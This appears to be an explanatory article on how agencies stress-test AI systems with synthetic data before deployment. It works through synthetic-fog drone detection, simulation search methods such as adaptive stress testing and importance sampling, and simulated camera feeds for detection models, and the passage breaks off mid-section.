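# Testing public-sector AI on synthetic data before deployment

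## What does it mean to stress-test an AI system on synthetic data?

To stress-test an AI system is to test it under conditions deliberately harder or rarer than usual in order to find failures. Synthetic data come from a simulator, a generative model or the deliberate alteration of real data, rather than from recordings of real use. Government agencies stress-test systems on synthetic data when they have to judge a system before deployment but have few real examples of the conditions that worry them. For example, a defence ministry may test a target detector on computer-drawn terrain, and a benefits office may test its software on invented applications.

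Drone detection is a typical case. In 2018 drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours, and airlines cancelled more than 1,000 flights. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) cites reports that fog and light precipitation had weakened the visual and thermal cameras. A detector has to work in fog at such an airport and in dust at a desert base, yet footage of either is scarce. The 318 paired colour and infrared drone videos in Anti-UAV300 show only clear weather. *RB-Dust* (2023), a dataset of real dust over fields, has only 200 images. For *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (2022), which the US Army funded, researchers had to run smoke generators and match their pictures with measurements of the haze.

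Levy Birkental and colleagues made their own fog instead. They took the colour videos of Anti-UAV300 and blended every pixel with grey, using a standard formula for light that passes through haze:

foggy pixel = clear pixel × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance from the camera to the object, β is the density of the fog, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Ten values of β, from 0.05 to 0.14, gave ten foggy versions of each test video. The drone appeared in the same place in every version, so the boxes people had drawn around it in the clear video remained correct.

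The system under test (the model whose behaviour the testers examine) was YOLOv5m, a common object detector that the team had trained on clear images. It scored 0.567 in clear air, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures both how well it finds drones and how closely it outlines them. The score fell to 0.373 in the thinnest fog, 0.066 at the sixth fog level and 0.022 in the thickest fog. The detector found 92% of the drones in clear air and 38% at the third fog level. Most of the loss came at the lower fog levels, so a test with only one clear set and one thick-fog set would not have shown the level at which the detector fails.

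### Kinds of synthetic data

*Not real*, Kasmire and Magder's introduction for users of the UK Data Service, defines synthetic data as "generated rather than observed". *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer for the United Nations disarmament research institute, describes two broad ways to generate them, by reproducing the patterns of an original dataset or by using knowledge of how something works. With the second method, the throws of a weighted die can be synthesised from physics without a record of any throws. The difference matters to testers because data that imitate a record carry over its omissions, while data generated from physics can cover conditions that nobody has recorded, provided that the physics is right.

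The fog videos are altered real data. The defence contractor Thales (2026) describes a similar step, in which developers make UK data look as if they were collected in snow or desert. Altering real videos has the advantage of keeping the background, camera noise and drone real, but the rest of the scene does not adjust to match the change. For example, Levy Birkental and colleagues note that their grey fog suits daylight better than the night-time videos in the same collection.

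In physics-based rendering, artists or programs build a whole scene from three-dimensional shapes, materials and lights, and software computes what a camera would record. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) used this method to produce 55,187 images for drone detection in cities, in three seasonal settings and in rain, snow and fog of several severities. The software already has the position of every object in the scene, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

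Developers use other methods to create synthetic case records. They usually fit a model to real records and then draw new records from it, an approach that the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes in *Synthetic data*. Simpler methods draw each field separately. England's National Health Service offers more than 200 artificial health datasets made this simpler way, and *Applications in the Public Sector*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, notes that they cannot preserve complex relationships between fields. For example, an artificial patient could have an age and a diagnosis that are each plausible but never occur together in real patients.

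In a rule-based simulation, people write rules for how a process works and a computer runs them. An agent-based simulation gives each simulated person, vehicle or unit its own rules, and events follow from how they interact. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, mention an example where simulated people moved around a building and a neural network learned from their paths to spot unusual movements. The same approach suits battles and supply chains, where the tester cares more about a sequence of events than a single picture.

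Synthetic data now also includes text and dialogue generated by language models. GovTech lists synthetic queries as a way to run pre-release checks on chatbots that answer from a store of documents, and a language model can write thousands of these queries. It can also play a simulated claimant, which is a scripted or model-generated person who applies for or asks about a public service during a test.

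Military testers also sort simulations by which people and things in them are real. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment in real places, as Sandia National Laboratories explain in *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)*. In a virtual simulation, real people use simulated equipment in a simulated environment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In a constructive simulation, the people are simulated too. One exercise can combine all three. ExecutiveGov reported in *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* that the US Army planned to fly its target-recognition software at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which would be closest to a live simulation.

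### Training data, test data and distributions

Training data are the examples used to set a model's internal parameters. Test data are examples not used in training, so the model's score on them is evidence of how it will handle new cases. Developers commonly hold back 10 to 30% of their data for testing, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and may reserve part of that for outside testers. The fog study illustrates why the separation has to be strict. The researchers chose the best version of their detector using clips from the same videos as the training clips, and it scored 0.698 on those clips but 0.567 on entirely separate videos.

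A data distribution describes what appears in a dataset, how often, and in what combinations. For drone footage, it would cover the weather, the light, the size of the drone and its position in the frame. Anti-UAV300 has no fog, and most of its drones are near the centre of the frame because an operator was turning the camera to follow them. A model trained on one distribution often does worse on another. Anyone who makes synthetic data chooses a distribution, knowingly or not. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* describes the usual procedure as measuring the percentage of each feature in the source data and reproducing it. Small groups can also be enlarged for "what if" scenarios, an option that stress tests use heavily.

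Data that is excellent for training can still make a poor test. Liu and David describe a training method called domain randomisation, in which developers randomly vary the lighting, textures and backgrounds of synthetic images, with little concern for realism, so that the model stops relying on those features. In one experiment they report, such images produced a better object detector than real data alone. But a high score on those images would be weak evidence of how well the detector performs on real scenes, which look different. *Beyond Clear Skies* uses rendered images for training and draws its evidence that they help from real datasets.

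A synthetic test set can also share the gaps of the training set. *AI Insights* warns that if developers configure both in a similar way, a model may pass its tests and then fail on real data. *SimD3* (2026), another synthetic drone dataset, was created partly because many earlier ones do not model birds. A detector that mistakes gulls for drones can still pass a test that contains no gulls. Synthetic case records may likewise lack some of the outliers in the original data, as the UK Statistics Authority notes in *Synthetic Data and Ethics*. This matters because much of the purpose of a stress test is to check how a system handles outliers.

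### Why agencies use synthetic tests

In the drone case, testers use synthetic images because real foggy ones are scarce. HazyDet, a benchmark for detecting objects from drones in haze, has 2,000 synthetic image pairs in its test set, while a companion set has 600 real foggy images, according to *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025). Civilian agencies face the same shortage with extreme weather and rare illnesses, two examples from *AI Insights*.

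Other tests are too dangerous to run for real. The Department of Defense recommends simulation for life-threatening situations and for large numbers of complex threats, which no test range can stage in every combination. At airports the danger is explosives. Security Magazine reported in *DHS awards $1 million to support machine learning development for airport security* that the US Department of Homeland Security paid a small company to simulate travellers and baggage, though the data were for training the algorithms in explosive-detection equipment, not testing them.

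Secrecy restricts the use of data that do exist. Deng cites a survey in which US defence personnel named isolated data stores and closed-off departments among the main obstacles to using their own data. Thales recommends synthetic data as a way to model systems without risk to operational security. Homeland Security has the same problem on the civilian side. Biometric Update quotes one of its managers as saying it is "highly challenging" to share sensitive data between organisations for testing and training. According to GovExec (2024), the department had asked companies for synthetic data generators for cases where real data are missing or where using them would endanger privacy, civil liberties or security.

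Privacy matters most to agencies that hold records about the public. DWP Digital's *Why synthetic data could be useful for a government department* (2021) explains the UK benefits department's interest in synthetic data. The department had three suppliers each produce 10 million artificial records from about 5 million source records, and it gave privacy particular weight when comparing the results. The trial used open data and was about sharing and analysis, not testing AI. Armed forces also hold personal data, and the US Department of Defense treats disguising it as an ordinary step in preparing a dataset.

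Validation means checking how accurately a simulation represents the real world for a stated purpose, and how well an agency can do this depends on why it used synthetic data. If the real data are secret or private, someone with the right clearance can still compare them with the synthetic version. But if real data are scarce because the situation is rare or dangerous, the agency has little to check the simulation against.

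### Finding a failure, ranking systems and estimating a failure rate

The validity gap is the difference between what a synthetic test indicates about a system and what real use would show. How large a gap an agency can tolerate depends on why it is testing. It can tolerate the largest gap when it wants to find a failure, a smaller one when it wants to rank competing systems, and the smallest when it wants to estimate a failure rate. A failure rate is the share of cases, under a stated mix of conditions, in which the system fails by a stated criterion.

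To find a failure, testers need a scene that could plausibly occur and a system that fails in it for a reason that would also hold in reality. The fog need not be exact, and in the drone study it was far from exact. Anti-UAV300 contains no distances, so the researchers used a formula that treats the centre of the picture as farthest away, which made the fog thickest where most of the drones were. For a picture 1,920 pixels wide, the formula leaves about 11% of the original contrast at the centre in the thinnest fog and about 0.2% in the thickest, so even the thinnest fog is severe there. The researchers then repeated the test with fog spread evenly over the picture. The score again dropped steeply at the lower fog levels, so the odd geometry does not explain the early collapse. That is enough to justify looking for real foggy footage, and if the system turns out to handle real fog well, the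 agency has lost only the effort of checking.

Ranking systems requires more, because the simulation's errors must not favour one system over another. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second version of the detector on an equal mix of clear and foggy images. It beat the first at all ten fog levels, by 0.496 to 0.373 in the thinnest fog and by 0.093 to 0.022 in the thickest, and it stayed ahead at the three levels where the team also tried darker and brighter fog. This ranking could hold in real fog even if every score is wrong. However, the same formula generated the fog in the second version's training images and in the test, which may explain some of its lead. Testing both versions on the evenly spread fog would have partly checked this, but the team tested only the first. In clear air the first version is better, by 0.567 to 0.515, so the choice between them depends on how often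 the site has fog.

An estimate of the failure rate is the most demanding, since the simulation has to be right about the size of the problem in each condition and the tester has to know how common each condition is:

failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of real use in that condition × share of cases that fail in it)

The first version of the detector missed about 8% of drones in clear air and 62% at the third fog level. Given these same test results, its overall miss rate at a site would depend on how often drones appeared in fog. At a site with only these two conditions, the detector would miss about 11% of drones if 5% of appearances were in the fog, and about 19% if 20% were.

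The score at each fog level depends on how the fog is drawn. Spreading the fog evenly, with no other change, raised the score from 0.373 to 0.492 in the thinnest fog and fivefold, from 0.022 to 0.114, in the thickest. The levels also don't correspond to any fixed visibility. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) uses values of β from 0.4 to 3.6 and cites other studies with values up to 0.02 and from 2 to 4. The numbers differ mainly because each study measures distance in its own way. An airport that wanted to know how often this detector would miss a drone would need its own weather records and enough footage of real fog to establish which synthetic level, if any, resembles foggy conditions on its runway.

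## How do testers search a simulation for failures?

The fog study varied one condition, fog density, and tried ten values. Most systems face many conditions at once, and the combinations soon become too numerous for any computer to run, so testers need a method for choosing which ones to simulate. The right method depends on what they want to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure rate. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) is a textbook on the mathematics and algorithms for validating systems such as automated cars and aircraft.

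### From a written requirement to a test case

A computer cannot test a requirement such as "the vehicle shall respond safely to other traffic". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, subjective or untestable. Testers first have to translate the requirement into scenario parameters, the numbers and settings that distinguish one scenario from another, such as speed, distance or fog density. They also need a pass/fail criterion that software can check.

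Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, show how to do this for automated cars. One of their requirements is that the car detect a vehicle cutting into its lane and avoid hitting it. They made the other vehicle hold a constant speed, so each scenario has only two parameters, the gap between the vehicles and the difference in their speeds when the lane change begins. They took realistic values from 11,701 cut-ins in a public dataset of recorded driving. For each combination they calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake and compared this with how hard human drivers brake. They dropped the combinations that required almost no braking and those in which a crash was unavoidable, since such a crash would not be the system's fault.

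The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. The team ran every case three times because the software does not always behave the same way, and counted a collision in any run as a failure. The system passed all 36 cut-in cases but only 6 of the 14 driving skills in the full test. It failed unprotected left turns, for example, although only 2.6% of those runs ended in a collision.

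The criterion determines which problems a test can find. Autoware.Universe passed the cut-in test, yet it overreacted in 81% of the runs. Braking too hard can cause a rear-end collision, but the scenario had no car behind Autoware's.

After a failure, testers look for the component or combination of conditions that caused it. In one simulated drive, Autoware.Universe stopped at a green light and blocked the junction. Liu and colleagues traced this to a module that predicted the paths of other cars without accounting for traffic lights. It had predicted that a car facing a red light would drive straight through.

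### Grids, combinations and space-filling designs

In grid testing, testers choose a few values of each parameter and run every combination. Suppose a test of a drone detector has six parameters (fog density, light level, distance, drone size, drone speed and background) with five values each. The full grid has 5⁶ = 15,625 runs, and a seventh parameter would raise this to 78,125. A grid works well for two or three parameters, when testers can draw the results as a map and see where the system begins to fail.

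Combinatorial testing needs far fewer runs because each pair of values, or each triple, only has to occur together once. The drone example has 375 pairs of values. Each run covers 15, and 25 well-chosen runs cover them all. Covering every triple takes 125 runs. The method suits parameters with distinct options, such as the type of sensor or the season, and it relies on failures depending on only a few conditions at once. If the detector fails only when a small drone appears in thick fog at dusk, the 25-run set has a one in five chance of including that combination.

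Space-filling designs spread the runs evenly over parameters that vary continuously. A common one is the Latin hypercube. For 49 runs, testers divide the range of each parameter into 49 bands and use each band exactly once, so they try 49 different fog densities. A grid of seven fog densities and seven distances also takes 49 runs but tries only seven densities.

The cut-in test used a related design, with cases spaced more closely where the car had to brake harder. Liu and colleagues assume that a system that passes one case will probably pass similar cases, and that difficult cases must be more alike for this to hold. From this assumption they calculate how confident a tester can be after the system passes every case, with a target of 95%. But software can also fail in isolated cases. In a longer simulated drive, Autoware.Universe got stuck at a small roundabout, but only when it and an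 entering car were in a particular position relative to each other. Evenly spaced test cases could easily have missed this failure.

### Random sampling

Grids and space-filling designs do not give a failure rate directly, because they include rare situations as often as common ones. In random sampling, the computer draws each scenario with the frequency expected in real use, and the share of runs that fail is an estimate of the failure rate. The precision of this estimate depends on the failure rate p and the number of runs n:

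relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (np))

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and the relative standard error expresses it as a fraction of the failure probability, p. If p is 0.0001, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 1,000,000 runs, of which about 100 would fail. With only 1,000 runs, testers would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, so seeing none would not show that the rate is zero. A system that fails a tenth as often needs ten times as many runs to reach the same relative standard error.

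Aviation has used simulation on this scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, to replace an older system called TCAS. A test counts as a failure if two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, which is called a near mid-air collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces results from studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In 75 million simulated encounters, near-collisions occurred in 0.044% of encounters with TCAS and 0.036% with ACAS X, a reduction of 17%. In another set of 100,000 encounters, the reduction was 54%. Both sets are too large for chance to explain the difference. The improvement depended on which encounters were simulated, and running more of either set would not have shown which figure applies to real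 airspace.

### Adaptive stress testing

In random sampling, nearly all runs test situations that the system handles well. In adaptive stress testing, an optimiser steers the simulation towards failure and searches for the most likely path to it. Lee and colleagues, who were on the ACAS X validation team, used this method to test prototypes of the system. Their optimiser influenced how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction from ACAS X.

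The optimiser learned by trial and error from a score with two parts:

- At each step of the encounter, it received the logarithm of the probability of the pilots' manoeuvres, so unlikely manoeuvres cost it more.
- At the end, it received a fixed bonus if a near-collision had occurred. Otherwise it received a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

The penalty guides the optimiser before it has found any failure, because a narrow miss scores better than a wide one. The logarithms make likely failures score higher. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reflects the probability of the whole sequence. For example, a failure that needs two manoeuvres, each with a probability of 1 in 100, has a probability of 1 in 10,000. One that needs five manoeuvres, each with a probability of 1 in 4, has a probability of about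 1 in 1,000, so it would score higher.

The team had ACAS X only as a compiled program and could not read its internal state, so they let the optimiser choose seeds. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator and determines every "random" event that follows. The optimiser used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried and returns more often to branches that scored well, while still exploring new ones.

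The team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with 2,000 simulations each and found near-collisions in 18 of them. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, they found near-collisions in 25. Random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the team's method. In one near-collision, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an instruction, so by the time the pilot began to climb, the other aircraft was above. In another, all three aircraft received the same instruction and closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation, because the aircraft coordinated their instructions in pairs. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

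The 100 encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the optimiser then picked the worst outcome from thousands of attempts. The 18 near-collisions it found are therefore not an 18% failure rate. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, so they don't prove that ACAS X was safe.

Adaptive stress testing can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side in 2,700 encounters and rewarded the optimiser when one system failed and the other did not. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. This is consistent with the random-sampling studies, which found ACAS X safer, but the ratio of the two counts does not measure how much safer it is, because the counts depend on how the optimiser searched.

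Another optimiser, described in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023), uses a fast statistical model that learns from completed runs to predict where the system will fail. This helps when each simulation takes a long time. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) built scenarios from real crashes in China and searched them for situations that were dangerous for Baidu's Apollo driving system. The search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing.

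### Importance sampling

A search that favours failures cannot give a failure rate unless the tester corrects for the favouritism. Importance sampling does this. As PyApprox's *Importance Sampling for Rare Events*, a tutorial hosted by Sandia National Laboratories, explains, testers deliberately sample the rare conditions too often and then multiply each result by a weight:

weight = probability of the scenario in real use / probability of the scenario in the test

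Suppose that dense fog occurs in 0.1% of a drone detector's operations, and that the detector fails in 10% of foggy cases and nowhere else. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Estimating that rate with a 10% relative error would take about 1,000,000 random runs, of which only about 1,000 would include fog.

Now suppose that the testers put fog in half the runs. Each foggy run gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The detector fails in 5% of all runs, and the testers' estimate is 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, as before. Since every failure has the same weight, the formula for random sampling still gives the relative error, with 0.05 in place of p:

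√((1 − 0.05) / (0.05n)) = 0.1, so n = 1,900

The same precision therefore takes about 1,900 runs instead of 1,000,000.

The testers would need only 900 runs if all of them were foggy, but they would then never see a failure in clear air. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the test can produce every situation in which the system might fail. It also becomes imprecise when failures occur where the testers did not expect them. In the half-fog test, a clear run has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or almost 2, so a single failure in clear air among the 1,900 runs would raise the estimate more than elevenfold, from 0.0001 to about 0.00115. Reijsbergen notes in a thesis on the method that the variance of the estimate can be infinite in extreme cases.

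A wrong assumption about the weather causes a different kind of error. If fog really occurs in 0.5% of operations, the true failure rate is 0.0005 and the estimate is five times too low, however many runs the testers make. Random sampling with the same wrong fog frequency would give the same wrong answer. The testers can still use the runs to recalculate the rate once they have better weather records.

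### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

Accelerated testing combines a learned search with importance sampling, so that testers see many more failures per run and can still estimate how often they would occur. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used it on automated cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. In their simulation, the surrounding cars usually drove as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them made a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network had learned. The team weighted each run by how likely its sequence of events was in ordinary traffic compared with the simulation. For example, if a driver would make a certain move once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulated driver made it once in ten, that move would multiply the run's weight by 0.001.

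In the main experiment, an automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. The researchers wanted the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs and the accelerated version about 91,000, some 2,100 times fewer. To check that the two methods agreed, the researchers ran far more of both. The car crashed about once in 6 million runs in ordinary traffic and about once in 300 in accelerated traffic, and after weighting, the crash rates matched within the precision of the experiment. The team then drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

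Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with estimates from their ordinary simulated traffic. Estimates can be unbiased in this sense even if the simulated traffic doesn't resemble traffic on real roads. The experiment varied the roads and the other vehicles but left out weather.

The 2026 Mcity study, a follow-up by much of the same team, ran Autoware.Universe for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. Measuring a rate this high hardly requires accelerated testing. If each mile counts as one run, random sampling would reach a 10% error in about 33,000 miles, compared with about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The method therefore reduces test mileage the most for systems that are nearly ready to deploy.

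The study checked its simulated traffic against real data more thoroughly than the earlier one did. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The rates agree partly because Liu and colleagues adjusted how often their simulated drivers made mistakes until the types of crash matched real statistics. They also gave Autoware.Universe the exact positions of all other vehicles instead of simulating its cameras and other sensors. Autoware.Universe's crash rate therefore reflects its decisions and excludes crashes it would have because it failed to detect something.

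### Reproducing a failure and checking that it is realistic

Testers should reproduce a failure before anyone acts on it. This can be difficult with machine learning. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons, including random starting values, the order of the training data and differences between versions of the same software library. Testers therefore need to store the exact model, software versions, scenario parameters and seeds. The ACAS X team could replay any near-collision because the search returned the list of seeds that had led to it.

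An exact replay helps developers find the cause of a failure, while repeated runs with new seeds show how often it occurs in that scenario. Three runs, as in the Mcity tests, are few for estimating that rate, because a failure that occurs in 20% of runs has a 51% chance of not appearing in any of the three. Testers can also change one condition at a time to see which ones the failure depends on. Lee and colleagues found that near-collisions rarely had a single cause. The near-collision in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay also depended on both aircraft turning towards each other and on earlier changes in altitude.

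Testers then have to ask whether the failure could happen outside the simulation. This check is especially important with an optimiser, which gets the same bonus for a failure caused by a simulator error as for a real one. The probabilities in its score don't correct for this if they come from the same faulty simulator. In some of the ACAS X near-collisions, a pilot first flew in the opposite direction to the instruction, or suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. Pilots rarely do either, and the simulation overstated the likelihood of the sudden manoeuvres because it left out the earlier alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic. In another case, it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

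A system's developers can often confirm that a failure is real. Liu and colleagues reported the roundabout problem to the developers of Autoware.Universe, who found a fix. The team also ran the software in a real car on the Mcity track, surrounded by simulated traffic, and saw crashes like those in the simulation. In one, a simulated car ran a red light, and the real car braked but still hit it in the simulation. This was evidence that the failures persist with a real car's steering and brakes. The test provided no evidence about the sensors, because the team again supplied the other vehicles' positions directly.

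Even a realistic failure may not be worth fixing. ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by warning pilots earlier, but it would also warn them in many encounters that were never dangerous. Reducing unnecessary alerts was one of the reasons for replacing TCAS. Lee and colleagues concluded that the designers had to weigh the two risks by how often each situation occurs.

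## What can simulated sensor feeds show about detection models?

The Mcity tests bypassed the car's cameras and other sensors. To test a detection model, developers have to simulate the sensor feed, meaning the camera images, radar returns or other measurements the model uses to detect objects. They can then change the distance, the weather or the sensor and measure how many objects the model still detects.

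### How a simulator builds an image

Light from a scene passes through the air and a lens to a detector chip, and software processes the chip's output into the image the model receives. A simulator has to imitate each of these stages and can introduce errors at any of them.

The usual errors in a simulated scene are missing objects and wrong shapes. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) used one downloaded 3D model for each of ten military vehicles. Real vehicles of one type can differ in their side skirts, fuel tanks and turret positions, so a good score on one version is weak evidence about the others.

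The atmosphere reduces contrast more at greater distances, as in the fog formula, and turbulence distorts outlines. If the simulator has the wrong distances, it puts the fog in the wrong places, as happened in the drone study.

In *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019) simulate the blur from a satellite camera's optics with a modulation transfer function, which gives the share of contrast that the lens preserves at each level of detail. Simulations often blur the whole image equally, although real lenses usually blur more towards the edges. *SOLAS* (2025), a method for driving simulators, divides the image into up to 32 × 24 regions and blurs each one differently.

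The detector divides the image into pixels and converts the light in each pixel into electrons. If the pixels are too coarse for the lens, fine patterns turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. The detector also adds noise:

noise = √(N + r²)

The noise in a pixel is √(N + r²), where N is the number of electrons that the light produces and r is the read noise from the electronics. With a read noise of 10, a bright pixel with 10,000 electrons has noise of about 100, or 1% of the signal. A dark pixel with 100 electrons has noise of about 14, or 14%. A simulator that leaves out this noise makes dim scenes too easy for the detection model.

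The order in which a simulator adds blur and noise also matters. In a real camera, the lens blurs the light before the detector adds noise. If a developer adds the noise first, the blur averages much of it away. Averaging over blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, for example, cuts the noise to a third.

Processing includes rounding brightness to a fixed number of levels, sharpening, compression and resizing. Errors arise when the simulated steps differ from those in the real camera. The test also has to use the model that the agency will deploy. Small drones often carry a smaller version of a detector because their computers are limited, and testing the larger version would overstate what the drone can detect.

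### Altering, rendering and generating images

Testers who alter real images keep the real scene, but they can only make the image worse. Jaffe and colleagues note that their simulator cannot produce a sharper or less noisy picture than the original. The original labels remain correct unless an object moves within the image. Lens distortion and camera shake can move an object, and the tester then has to move its label too. Thick fog may completely hide a labelled drone. An airport would still count the undetected drone as a miss, but such images are useless for comparing two detectors because neither could find it.

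Rendering from 3D models gives full control over the viewpoint and exact labels. Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026) note in *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* that the images contain only the variations that somebody modelled. Exact labels can also make a test unfair. The software has the position of a vehicle even when it is behind a wall, and if it draws a box there, the detector is marked down for missing something no camera could see. Developers can avoid this by drawing boxes only around visible pixels.

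A diffusion model is a generative model that turns random noise into an image in small steps, usually guided by a text description. It needs no 3D models and can produce images that look like photographs, but it does not record where objects are in them. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026), researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, adapted a separate diffusion model to each of 15 types of military vehicle, using 8 or 24 photographs per type. To label the generated images, they used a second AI model to search each one for a "military vehicle" and kept its best bounding box. They assumed that each image showed the type of vehicle the diffusion model was supposed to draw.

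The boxes looked accurate when the team inspected them, and the images helped in training. As test data, though, the images would have several weaknesses. If the diffusion model gives a vehicle the wrong turret, the label does not change. One prompt asked for an armoured vehicle with a support truck passing by, and because each picture gets only one box, a detector that also found the truck could be marked down for a false alarm. The diffusion models also tended to draw vehicles from the front or slightly to the side, whatever viewpoint was requested, so a tester who asked for rear views might get mostly front views.

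The team partly solved this by giving the diffusion model outlines from rendered 3D vehicles, which fixed the viewpoint and supplied the bounding boxes, but this method again requires 3D models.

Fokkinga and colleagues also compared the two kinds of image as training data, testing the detectors on 449 real photographs. A detector trained only on rendered images scored 26.6 out of 100, and one trained only on diffusion images scored 48.8 when the diffusion models had learned from 8 photographs per vehicle. But adding rendered images to those 8 photographs raised the score from 62.9 to 77.8, while adding diffusion images raised it to 70.9. The researchers think this is because the rendered images covered more viewpoints. Covering many viewpoints is even more important in a stress test than in training.

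### Pixels on a target

Detection at long range depends heavily on how many pixels an object covers. For a camera looking straight at its target, the calculation is:

ground distance per pixel = range × pixel pitch / focal length

Pixel pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring pixels on the chip. If a camera has a pixel pitch of 5 micrometres and a 50 mm lens, each pixel covers 1,000 m × 0.000005 m / 0.05 m = 0.1 m at a distance of 1 km, so a 4.5 m long vehicle seen from the side spans 45 pixels. At 3 km, each pixel covers 0.3 m and the vehicle spans 15 pixels.

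To turn this into a test, the tester starts with sharp pictures of vehicles at 1 km or closer and produces a version for each longer range. For 3 km, a picture taken at 1 km has to shrink to a third of its width. Shrinking also averages out noise, so the tester has to add noise back, as well as the extra haze. The detector then runs on every version with the same confidence threshold. Suppose that 200 pictures at each range give these results:

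| Range | Pixels along the vehicle | Vehicles detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 45 | 96% |
| 1.5 km | 30 | 94% |
| 2 km | 22.5 | 88% |
| 2.5 km | 18 | 61% |
| 3 km | 15 | 24% |

Detection drops sharply beyond 2 km. If the agency requires 80% detection, a straight line between the neighbouring results puts the limit at about 2.15 km, or 21 pixels. The tester would then run more versions between 2 and 2.5 km to locate the limit more precisely. The average over all five ranges would be 73%, which doesn't match the detector's performance at any of them.

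The next step is to find out why it collapses. Haze with a density of 0.5 per kilometre leaves 61% of the contrast at 1 km but only 22% at 3 km, so the vehicle gets fainter as well as smaller. The tester can separate the two effects by repeating the test without haze, and then with haze but the vehicle kept at 45 pixels. If size is the problem, a 100 mm lens would help, since it puts 30 pixels on the vehicle at 3 km. But if the lens opening stays the same, each pixel receives about a quarter of the light. Jaffe and colleagues saw this trade-off in their simulated satellite images, where longer lenses gave finer detail and more noise.

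Their experiment differs from this example because they trained a new model for every simulated camera. Their results indicate how well a camera could work with a model made for it. An agency that already has a model needs to keep it fixed and change only the images.

### Image perturbation tools

The US Defense Department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a programme of shared software for such tests. One of its tools, the open-source Natural Robustness Toolkit from the software company Kitware, alters existing images to imitate haze, vibration, poor focus, turbulence or a different sensor. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) explains that test engineers often have to check a supplier's performance claims without access to the model's workings or training data. The toolkit suits them because it needs only the model's output. Another JATIC tool, MAITE, provides a common interface,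 so testers can switch to another model or type of image damage without changing the rest of the test.

Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* demonstrates the method on one drone photograph of a street. A standard detector found 23 people and vehicles in the clear picture. Kitware then added haze at 30 levels, on a scale from 0 to 2.7. The detector's score fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at about 2.5, but it had already stopped finding small and distant objects at about 1.0. In the tutorial, an object is small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 × 32). If the vehicle in the range example is 2 m high, it would cover about 900 pixels at 1 km, which already counts as small, and about 100 at 3 km.

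The details of the demonstration show how easily a tester can misread a curve like this:

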